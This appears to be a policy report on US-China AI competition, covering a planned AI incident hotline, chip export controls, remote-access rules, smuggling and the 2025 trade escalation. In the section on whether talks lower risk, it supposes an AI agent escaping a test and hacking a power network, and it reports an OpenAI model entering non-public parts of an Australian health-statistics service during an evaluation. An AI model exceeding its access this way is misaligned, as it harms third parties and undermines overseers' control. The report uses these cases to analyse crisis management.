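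The Shenzhen understanding covers all military decisions that use AI, while the Lima one covered only nuclear use, but it has much weaker support because the evidence for it is one official's interview. "Involved" is also looser than "control". An officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is involved in the decision but may not control it in any useful sense.

As of the 17th, the governments had not announced a date for the promised November round apart from the summit, EconoTimes reported. A conversation between the presidents might count as an "exchange" on a generous reading, but it is a poor substitute for a session in which officials work through an agenda. An analyst should look for a date and a list of delegates before recording the round as held. The next obvious occasion for news is the leaders' fourth meeting of the year, which Newsroom America's *Bessent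 Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) places in Miami.

### Whether talking lowers the risk

Supporters of talks worry most about accidents that look like attacks. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and a mistake in the set-up lets the agent reach the internet, where it breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The defenders see an intrusion from the United States and have no quick way to tell whether it is a failed test or a military operation. If the agent is fast, they may have to respond before they know.

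Something similar to the first half of this story has already happened. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because Australia is a US ally, its government had little reason to suspect an American attack, but Beijing would have more reason to suspect one after a similar intrusion.

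Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) makes the Chinese version of this argument in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao expects that people will find it hard to tell system failures from deliberate acts, and that the speed of AI will leave them less time to do so. Talk of a "race" makes this worse because it encourages officials to read even a precaution as an offensive move. Since trust is low, Xiao thinks sweeping agreements may be unrealistic and prefers small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, shared terminology, and joint or parallel exercises on system failures.

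A group of US and Chinese security experts reached a similar conclusion in an unofficial dialogue that helps inform official talks. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The group's proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. The governments announced their incident channel little more than a week after this report. The timing does not show that the experts persuaded anyone, but unofficial groups can work out the details of an idea before a government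 has to defend it.

Sceptics have three complaints about talks, and the evidence for each is different.

The simplest reason to read little into the dialogue is that a government gives up little by agreeing to talk. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. A government that sincerely wants restraint and one that only wants to look responsible would both agree to a dialogue on these terms, so we can infer little about a government's intentions from its agreement.

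A second complaint is that officials give away knowledge in talks. Chow's former US officials see this as an advantage, but Beijing can hope to learn just as much about the United States. The risk depends mostly on the subject. Officials would reveal almost nothing by agreeing on a definition of an "AI incident", but they could reveal a good deal by comparing methods for testing a model's hacking skills.

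The last complaint is that talks let a government keep racing while appearing to act on safety, because it can point to them whenever critics ask what it is doing. Washington tightened its chip rules in the week of the November summit, which fits this complaint but fits equally well with wanting both to stay ahead and to avoid an accidental war. A government with both aims would restrict chips and set up a hotline, and Bessent presented US policy in roughly those terms.

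These complaints are stronger objections to agreed limits than to incident channels. A promise to hold back means little if the other side is insincere and nobody can check. Governments that are racing as hard as they can can still benefit from warning each other about a runaway system, because neither wants a war over a software fault. Xiao similarly wants to separate managing risks from competing over capabilities.

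Incident channels, however, have their own credibility problem, because a deliberate attacker would also claim that the attack was an accident. To be believed, a government may have to make some sacrifice, such as shutting the system down or handing over its activity logs, which could reveal how a leading model works. A channel that carries only messages may therefore fail in the cases where it matters most. Methods for verifying limits on AI could also help a government prove that an incident was accidental, which is a good reason to pursue verification research even while binding limits remain unlikely.

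### Telling a working channel from an announced one

According to EconoTimes, the public materials in mid-November 2026 did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. Three tests would show whether the channel has been put into practice.

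One test of an incident channel is whether each government has named the office that sends and receives messages. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987 and which still keep a line open around the clock (Al-Sayed 2026, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*). Much of their traffic is routine notices that arms control agreements require, such as advance warning of missile launches, so staff on both sides use the system constantly and would notice if it failed. No treaty requires such notices on the AI channel, so Washington and Beijing would need to create a routine of their own, perhaps a monthly exchange of reports on minor incidents.

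The office a country names to run the channel can share only the incidents it knows about. The OpenAI case began inside a private company, and a government depends on its companies to tell it about such incidents. An analyst should therefore also check whether each country requires AI developers to report serious incidents promptly to that office.

Exercises are a stronger test of the channel. The two offices could work through an invented case, such as the runaway agent in the power company's network, and record how long the receiving side took to acknowledge the message and reach someone with authority to act. They could also check whether both sides would have classed the event as reportable. Such a drill would reveal very little about either country's models, so if the governments declined to hold one, that would suggest they value the channel mainly as an announcement.

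The best evidence that an incident channel works is its use in a real incident, because a line can exist and still go unanswered. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence ministry turned down a request for a call between the two defence ministers, although the ministries had been linked by a direct telephone line since 2008. The most convincing use of the AI channel would be for a government to embarrass itself by reporting a failure in one of its own country's systems before the other side had discovered it. Officials might keep such a warning secret for years, though, so a lack of public reports is only weak evidence that nobody has used the channel.

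## Open competition, export controls and Chinese countermeasures

Rung 3 of the eight-rung ladder is for measures that strengthen a government's own side, and rung 4 is for measures meant to deny the rival something. A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the government would still want the measure if it had no effect on the rival. If China had no AI industry, Washington would still want more power stations for its data centres, but it would have no reason to stop Nvidia from selling chips in Shanghai. This test is more reliable than judging measures by their effects, since a large subsidy may hurt foreign companies more than a narrow ban does.

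By this test, most government spending on AI is open competition. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a national network that China launched in 2022 to pool computing power. Its target was more than 300 exaflops by 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The Chinese state also steers research money to private companies working on "bottleneck technologies".

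Recruitment is usually competition too, because a government that hires a foreign scientist wants the scientist's skills. In October 2022, however, BIS began to require US citizens and residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. This requirement belongs on rung 4 because its purpose was to deprive those plants of expertise. Some laws contain measures that belong on different rungs. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories in the United States (rung 3) and bars those that take the money from expanding advanced production in China for ten years (rung 4).

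Washington restricts chips and Beijing restricts minerals partly because a government can only withhold what its rival cannot easily get elsewhere. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 countries and their partners across eight layers of the AI industry. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. It rates the G7 group dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services, and slightly ahead in communications networks. The two are level in AI models.

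### Five steps within rung 4

US controls have grown largely by closing ways around earlier ones. A Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip may try to have one made in China, buy one through a middleman, set up a company abroad or rent one. The five steps below follow that order.

| Step | What needs a licence | Way round that it closes | What makes it harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed chips | Chips above a set performance going to China | Buying directly | A lower performance limit; refusal as the default |
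| Chipmaking tools | The machines and parts that make advanced chips | Making chips at home | Covering servicing and spare parts; allies adopting the same rules |
| Named firms | Everything under US export law going to a listed firm | Buying through a suspected middleman | Covering the firm's affiliates too |
| Third countries | Chips going to places from which they may be passed on | Buying through a company abroad | More countries and fewer exemptions |
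| Rented computing | Chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies | Using chips without owning them | A lower threshold; licensing the rental itself |

The order reflects how far a control reaches beyond a direct sale, and is a poor guide to how much damage the control does. Banning sales of tools to a whole country does far more harm than listing one small trader, although listing is a later step.

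A chip control combines a technical limit, which determines which chips need an export licence, with a policy for reviewing licence applications. US rules score a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) explains. BIS can review licence applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them, or case by case. It can therefore open or close the trade by changing the review policy, without altering which chips need a licence.

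Controls on chipmaking tools are harsher than controls on chips because they reduce future as well as present supply. A buyer refused a chip loses some computing power this year, but a factory refused a machine may lose years of progress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* tightened the tool controls in December 2024. A foreign direct product rule applies US export law to goods made abroad with American technology, so it restricts sales by companies in other countries, which offends allies. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* reports that Washington exempted countries that adopted similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. The Council on Foreign Relations credits US and allied tool controls with holding SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer,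 at the older "7-nanometre" generation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts particular firms by putting them on the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence to send a listed firm anything that US export law covers, even items they could send to a neighbouring firm without one. The Affiliates Rule would have greatly widened these restrictions by extending them to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year as part of the 2025 truce and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026).

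Controls on third countries bring other governments and their companies into the dispute. They can depend on where the chips are going or on who owns the buyer. The law firm Crowell (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are, so a Beijing company's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese. The November rule added controls based on location, requiring licences for five countries but exempting buyers headquartered in the US. Guo's complaint of "long-arm jurisdiction", carried by Xinhua, is about this reach into third countries.

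For years, export controls did not cover renting computing power because of how BIS defined an export. In 2009 it advised that selling computing capacity over a network was outside the rules, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nothing was exported because the chip never moved, so a Chinese developer could legally train a model in Malaysia on a chip that it could not legally import.

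### The H200 licences

In 2026 the US government loosened one control and tightened two others. It loosened the control on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that was no longer the company's best. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese buyers, and the administration negotiated a 25% share of the revenue. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

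BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)).

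Part of the explanation is that Beijing was running its own licensing system. China approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August and case by case, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company was thought to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In mid-November, Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China despite US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

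By the summer, the US chip control had almost disappeared if measured by licences but had hardly changed if measured by deliveries. For an escalation ladder, licences are the better record of what Washington was willing to allow. Deliveries are a better guide to how much computing power Chinese developers had, and so to how far behind their government might have felt.

### The November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on remote access in mid-November, and the rule took effect on the 19th. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Bessent's Treasury was thus behind both the American plans for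 the AI talks and the year's main restriction, so it is unlikely that the two came in the same week because one part of the government did not know what another was doing.

The rule regulates rental indirectly, by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips or more, so the threshold exempts small customers but covers any serious training project.

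Data centres that operate as one are counted together, so two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies exceed the limit even though neither does alone. An operator also cannot avoid the limit by importing chips for local customers and later renting them to Chinese ones. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, because it leaves factories fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not for a data centre.

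The opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) points out a weakness in this approach. The rule governs the supply of hardware and relies on what the supplier knows about a data centre's customers, but the rental contract itself still needs no licence. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate has not. If it became law, it would be a further step within rung 4, because Washington could then restrict a Chinese customer's use of chips that had been abroad for years.

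### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

How much an export control denies the rival depends on how many chips get through anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all China's computing power. Court documents and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide.

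China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap that large is consistent with smuggling, though it does not show what was inside the servers. Renting compute is the other large way around the export controls. *The China syndrome* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rental provides a quarter of China's AI compute.

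Smugglers are private actors, so smuggling counts on the ladder only if a government is behind it. The same article cites a report in *The New York Times* that China's Ministry of State Security has made circumventing AI controls a national priority. If the report is right, at least some smuggling is a state act. That smuggling fits best on rung 4, as a response to a restriction, because the smuggler buys the goods without breaking into anything.

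The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to tell legal rental from illegal diversion. The Singapore company rents out computing power and was one of Nvidia's largest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips, and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

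On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Its stated reason, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), was a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that this wording does not assert that any diversion took place. BIS can list a company on a risk alone, whereas prosecutors would have to prove a crime. The listing covers every item under US export law and carries a presumption of denial.

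Domestic politics explains the date of the listing, a week after the remote-access rule, at least as well as a wish to send Beijing a message. Commerce had reportedly stalled a listing for months despite pressure from Bessent, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. By the time Commerce posted the listing, doing nothing about Megaspeed would have been embarrassing.

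### China's tools

Beijing's measures can also be ranked by severity. Listing foreign firms, which restricts their trade or investment with China, is at the mild end. It has little effect on firms that do little business there, and in those cases it may serve mainly as a protest.

An antitrust case can hurt more and is easier to adjust. In December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its export controls on chipmaking tools, China's market regulator opened a case against Nvidia over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which the regulator had approved with conditions in 2020. Such a case can end in a fine, a change in business practice or no action, and officials can speed it up or pause it as relations change. They can describe it as ordinary law enforcement, so the other side can't be sure that it is retaliation. That ambiguity lets both governments avoid a confrontation,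 but it makes the case a poor signal.

Purchase bans take a market away from foreign companies, but they are hard to place on the ladder because they also protect Chinese producers. In May 2023 China's internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products of Micron, a US memory-chip maker, after a security review. That ban belongs on rung 4 because it singled out one American company. China's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips came after Washington had relaxed its own export rule, and they pushed Chinese developers towards domestic chips. By the test at the start of this section, these limits look mostly like open competition, since Beijing would want a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia suffered.

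Mineral export licences are the most severe of these tools because they can stop factories in many industries, including some in countries outside the dispute. Exporters must apply to the commerce ministry, which can approve, refuse or delay. The ministry doesn't have to announce a delay, so foreign buyers may run short before anyone knows whether Beijing has changed its policy. China introduced controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them that October, then suspended the wider set under the truce. Asia Society argues that mineral licensing has turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage.

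China has also used several tools at once. On 5 August 2026, after repeated restrictions on Chinese companies by the US telecommunications regulator, it tightened export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six US entities on its countermeasure list. It also suspended some factory inspections by US certification agencies. The commerce ministry called the package "overall restrained" and threatened further measures if Washington continued, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). Although the package spread the dispute to new products, the description is fair because China left its mineral waivers unchanged.

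### Beijing's answer to the November rule

The commerce ministry responded to the remote-access rule on 17 November. A spokesperson said China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). This was a clearer signal than Guo's "necessary measures" on the same day because the spokesperson named a condition, though not what the countermeasures would be. The condition was also vague, since the rule was already on its way into force and "insisting" could mean publishing it, enforcing it or refusing to negotiate over it.

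A week later, in a conciliatory step, China extended its suspension of curbs on critical minerals from 27 November to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). It had already extended its rare-earth waivers by two months on 9 November, before the rule appeared (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). No countermeasure aimed at the rule had become public by early December.

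Beijing may have decided not to retaliate, or it may be waiting until the rule hurts. The dates it chose leave both options open. The trade truce, the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule and both sets of Chinese mineral waivers all expire in January 2027, and existing data centres must have their licences by mid-February. China can retaliate by letting a waiver lapse, which an analyst watching only for new Chinese rules would miss.

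### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group, a research firm, has estimated how different US policies would affect the compute gap, the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all computing power available to Chinese firms. In its transactional scenario, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the large US cloud providers. In its enforcement scenario, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

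| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x, the peak | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x, up from 6x | 17x | 5x |

Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the "back doors" of smuggling and unregulated rental, which it has so far failed to do. The transactional policy then allows access through approved channels. Rhodium thinks a muddled middle course is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in influence at the White House will keep Washington from committing to either policy.

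The near-term estimate depends mainly on US choices, since China cannot build many chip factories by 2027. By 2030, if the US enforces its export controls, Chinese production accounts for the whole difference between a 17x gap and a 5x gap. The estimates count only computing power, so a 12x gap does not mean models twelve times as good. A developer with few chips can still improve its models by using the chips efficiently or by distilling an American model.

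### Whether controls prevent worse conflict or feed it

Defenders of export controls usually argue that they limit escalation by giving a worried government an option short of sabotage. Controls may also make it easier for the United States to be cautious. Rhodium describes an argument, which it associates with Anthropic and many advocates of tough controls, that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to justify slowing down, the United States can do so only if China slows too. Without controls, Washington would have to choose between racing at full speed and finding a harsher way to hold China back. This is plausible but hard to test, because the public record doesn't show acts of sabotage that governments considered and then dropped.

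Critics reply that controls speed up China's drive for self-reliance. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel's view that the restrictions will let China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". The Cipher Brief points to DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that scarcity produced more efficient methods. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) adds that American chip companies forgo growth when they lose Chinese customers, although it models broad controls that in effect cut US firms off from China.

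The evidence that self-reliance has closed the gap is weak so far. R1 depended on legally sold Nvidia chips. CFR forecast that even on very generous assumptions Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce only about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In congressional testimony of June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million on the American side. If output differs that much and the overall gap in computing power is only about sixfold, most of the computing power Chinese firms use must come from American chips they bought, rented or smuggled.

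China's treatment of the H200 also suggests that Beijing wants self-reliance whether or not Washington sells it chips. A critic can answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls that dependence is dangerous, and that lifting them now cannot change that. Both may be true, in which case tighter controls in 2027 would add little to China's existing drive for self-reliance.

If the critics are entirely right, enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese chip production and a transactional policy guarantees slow growth. Even then, Rhodium's figures put the 2030 gap at 5x under either policy. In every other combination, enforcement leaves the United States further ahead. Self-reliance is therefore not a good reason to expect a smaller American lead by 2030, unless controls push Chinese production beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. It could still be a reason to expect a smaller lead later.

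But the critics have better arguments about whether a larger lead makes the rivalry safer. One concerns TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A war would cut off China's supply of chips from those factories, so China has less to lose by fighting if it already can't buy them. The war would also deprive the United States of its main supplier.

Fear of falling behind leads to escalation more directly. Under strict enforcement the gap doubles in 2027, perhaps just as AI begins to do most AI research. If Chinese leaders expected the American lead to compound after that, they might turn to theft or sabotage while they could still catch up. The standard historical warning is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, months after Washington had cut off its oil. The comparison is imperfect because Japan was already fighting a war and its oil reserves were running down, while China makes some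 chips itself and its existing chips keep working.

Since 2022, China has answered American export controls mostly with restrictions of its own, which is some comfort to defenders of the controls. But this record is limited evidence of how China would respond to strict enforcement, because Chinese developers smuggled or rented a large share of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them. Beijing may have shown restraint partly because its developers could get around the controls.

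## The 2025 exchange over chips and rare earths: escalation and truce

In 2025 the United States and China twice increased their restrictions on each other and then backed away. The spring round was mostly about tariffs, and the autumn round was about export controls, especially on rare earths. China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in strong magnets and some chipmaking materials.

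Nearly all of this took place on rung 4 of the eight-rung ladder. An analyst who tracked only the rung would have recorded 4 all year and missed both the escalation and the de-escalation, so it helps to follow the episode move by move.

Tariffs need separate treatment from export controls because they tax imports rather than restrict exports. A uniform tariff on every trading partner would count as open competition, since Trump wanted tariffs whether or not they hurt China. A special rate for China that rises whenever Beijing retaliates belongs on rung 4.

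In the table, response time is the time between one government's move and the other's next move that was plausibly a response. Raising a tariff counts as vertical escalation, and extending measures to new kinds of goods or companies counts as horizontal escalation.

| Date in 2025 | Who | What the move restricted | Time to an answer | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | US | All Chinese goods (10% tariff) | 3 days | Vertical |
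| 4 February | China | US energy (10–15% tariff), exports of five minerals, two US companies | No clear answer | Horizontal |
| 3 March | US | All Chinese goods (10% more) | 1 day | Vertical |
| 2 April | US | All Chinese goods (34% more) | 2 days | Vertical |
| 4 April | China | All US goods (34% tariff), exports of seven rare earths | 4 days | Both |
| Mid-April | US | Nvidia's H20 chip | No clear answer | Horizontal |
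| 29 September | US | Companies at least half-owned by listed firms | 10 days | Horizontal |
| 9 October | China | Rare earths, including those in some foreign-made goods | 1 day | Both |
| 10 October | US | Threat of a further 100% tariff and controls on critical software | 20 days, to the Busan summit | Both |

### The spring round

China's first reply combined tariffs with export licences and company listings. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025) counts five rounds of escalation early in the year, each with a wide mix of Chinese restrictions. By 11 April, nine days after Trump announced the 34% tariff, the rates had reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones.

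China then stopped raising its tariffs. According to *Pacific Dialogue*, a chronology by Liang (2025) in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, China's tariff commission said that American goods no longer had a market in China at those rates and that it would ignore further increases. Once a tariff has priced a product out of the market, raising it again has no effect. The two governments had run out of useful vertical moves, which left them to put pressure on other goods. China had just begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and that month the US government halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It allowed sales again after Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue.

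Negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May. They cancelled the later tariff increases, suspended 24 points of the original 34-point increase for 90 days and left the other 10 in force. The truce nearly failed within weeks. The US complained that rare-earth licences were arriving too slowly, and in late May it restricted sales of chip-design software to China. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June, negotiators met in London on 9 June, and the US lifted the software restrictions in early July.

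### The autumn round

The second escalation began on 29 September with the Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of firms on the Entity List. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) presented the rule as closing a loophole, and most of it took effect at once. On 12 October, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington had kept adding restrictions since the two sides' talks in Madrid in mid-September, and that this rule alone affected thousands of Chinese companies.

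The rule may be a case of inadvertent escalation. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, argues that American agencies often produce such measures to pursue general strategy, without direct instructions from political leaders, and cites this rule as an example (Jia (2026), in *A rare opening for steadier China–U.S. relations in 2026*). BIS later estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure understates the trade at stake, because few companies apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse, but it suggests how an official could have considered the rule routine. The public record doesn't show whether anyone in the White House had considered how Beijing would react.

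China responded with much broader controls. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, chipmaking materials and components if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A German manufacturer, for example, would need a licence to sell a $1,000 motor component to a customer in Texas if it contained $1 worth of these metals. The ministry would in principle refuse licences for exports to military users. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, a class that includes all leading AI chips, and for developing AI with potential military uses.

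China borrowed much of this from the United States. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) compares the notice's reach over foreign goods to American export rules, and Geopolitechs finds its chip thresholds almost identical to those in US controls. The notice also covered subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies, as the Affiliates Rule did. China had long objected when the United States claimed this kind of reach, so Washington could easily recognise the copy as retaliation.

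The ten-day gap between the two measures is weaker evidence than it seems that the first prompted the second. The notice came with a detailed list of materials and a template for exporters' declarations, and it was one of several issued that day. Mondaq lists others on rare-earth technology, lithium batteries and artificial diamond-like materials, along with 14 foreign organisations added to China's unreliable entity list. Officials had probably begun drafting before 29 September. Beijing may have timed the package in response to the Affiliates Rule, or just used the rule to justify seeking leverage before the coming summit.

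Trump answered the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software from 1 November. On 14 October both countries began charging fees on each other's ships. But each government had left time to withdraw its most severe measures before they took effect. China's rules for foreign-made goods were not due to start until 1 December, and Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the end of October.

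### The terms agreed in Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the main commitments, which mostly came in pairs.

| Field | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariffs by 10 points and kept the higher April rates suspended | Suspended retaliatory tariffs |
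| Export controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth controls and promised general licences for several minerals |
| Shipping | Suspended port fees and related measures for a year | Removed its retaliatory measures |
| Companies and farm goods | Made no matching purchase pledge | Agreed to end cases against US chip companies and buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 |

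The American summary overstates the Chinese concessions. According to it, China would suspend all its retaliatory tariffs since 4 March, but China kept a 10% tariff on American goods. It also describes the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. But the consultancy China Briefing found in early 2026 that the April rare-earth controls were still in place, that China would issue general licences only for civilian use, and that it was unclear whether any of them covered exports to American companies.

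The United States also kept its older controls on advanced chips. The Busan truce therefore returned the rivalry roughly to its level in the summer of 2025, several steps above where it started the year.

### Comparison with 2018–2023

A dataset by two Swedish researchers, Fjellner and Ekelund, seems suited to showing whether such exchanges were normal. *Data for: The Changing Character of U.S.-China Economic Relations* lists 64 measures by which the two countries escalated their trade war between 1 January 2018 and 15 November 2023, an average of about 11 a year. It classifies each measure by type, such as tariff, sanction or ban.

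The total can't show whether tit-for-tat was typical, because a researcher would need to match each response to the measure that prompted it and count the measures that drew no response. Fjellner and Ekelund also include only acts aimed solely or mainly at the other country. China's October notice applied to exports worldwide, and the Affiliates Rule applied to subsidiaries of listed firms from any country, so a strict coder might leave out the two central moves of autumn 2025.

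Tit-for-tat was normal for tariffs in 2018 and 2019. The United States imposed seven rounds of tariffs in those years and China retaliated, according to a research summary on Newswise. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from about 4% to 24%, and the average Chinese tariff on US goods rose from about 9% to 23%.

The pattern was less regular for technology. The study based on the Swedish dataset, summarised in the Swedish Defence University's *From trade to security* (2026), found that the Biden administration moved from broad tariffs to restrictions on particular technologies, which it justified on national security grounds. China was slower to respond to these restrictions at first. It banned some purchases from Micron seven months after the chip controls of October 2022, and the link between the two is an inference. In December 2024, it responded to new US chip controls within a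 day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

One reason for the change is that China had more ways to retaliate. Medeiros and Polk (2025) describe the new set of laws and regulations it built after 2018 to do targeted economic harm to foreign companies and countries. The 2025 exchange was typical in form, but China's replies were faster and covered goods that American factories could not easily replace. The first pause also came sooner. The first trade war lasted 18 months before the two countries signed a limited deal in January 2020, whereas in 2025 they went from peak tariffs to a truce in a month.

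### Who had escalation dominance?

Many observers think China had escalation dominance in 2025 because of rare earths. The Takshashila Institution's *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare* (2026) notes that Beijing gave in to Trump's demands as late as 2018. In 2025, Trump kept returning to rare-earth licences in negotiations, and China Briefing observes that the subject seemed to displace his original complaints about subsidies and market access. In return for relief from a Chinese control, Washington then suspended a rule it had justified on national security grounds.

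American behaviour after the summit also fits this account. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration held back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. If that is right, China's control over minerals also gave it some protection on another rung.

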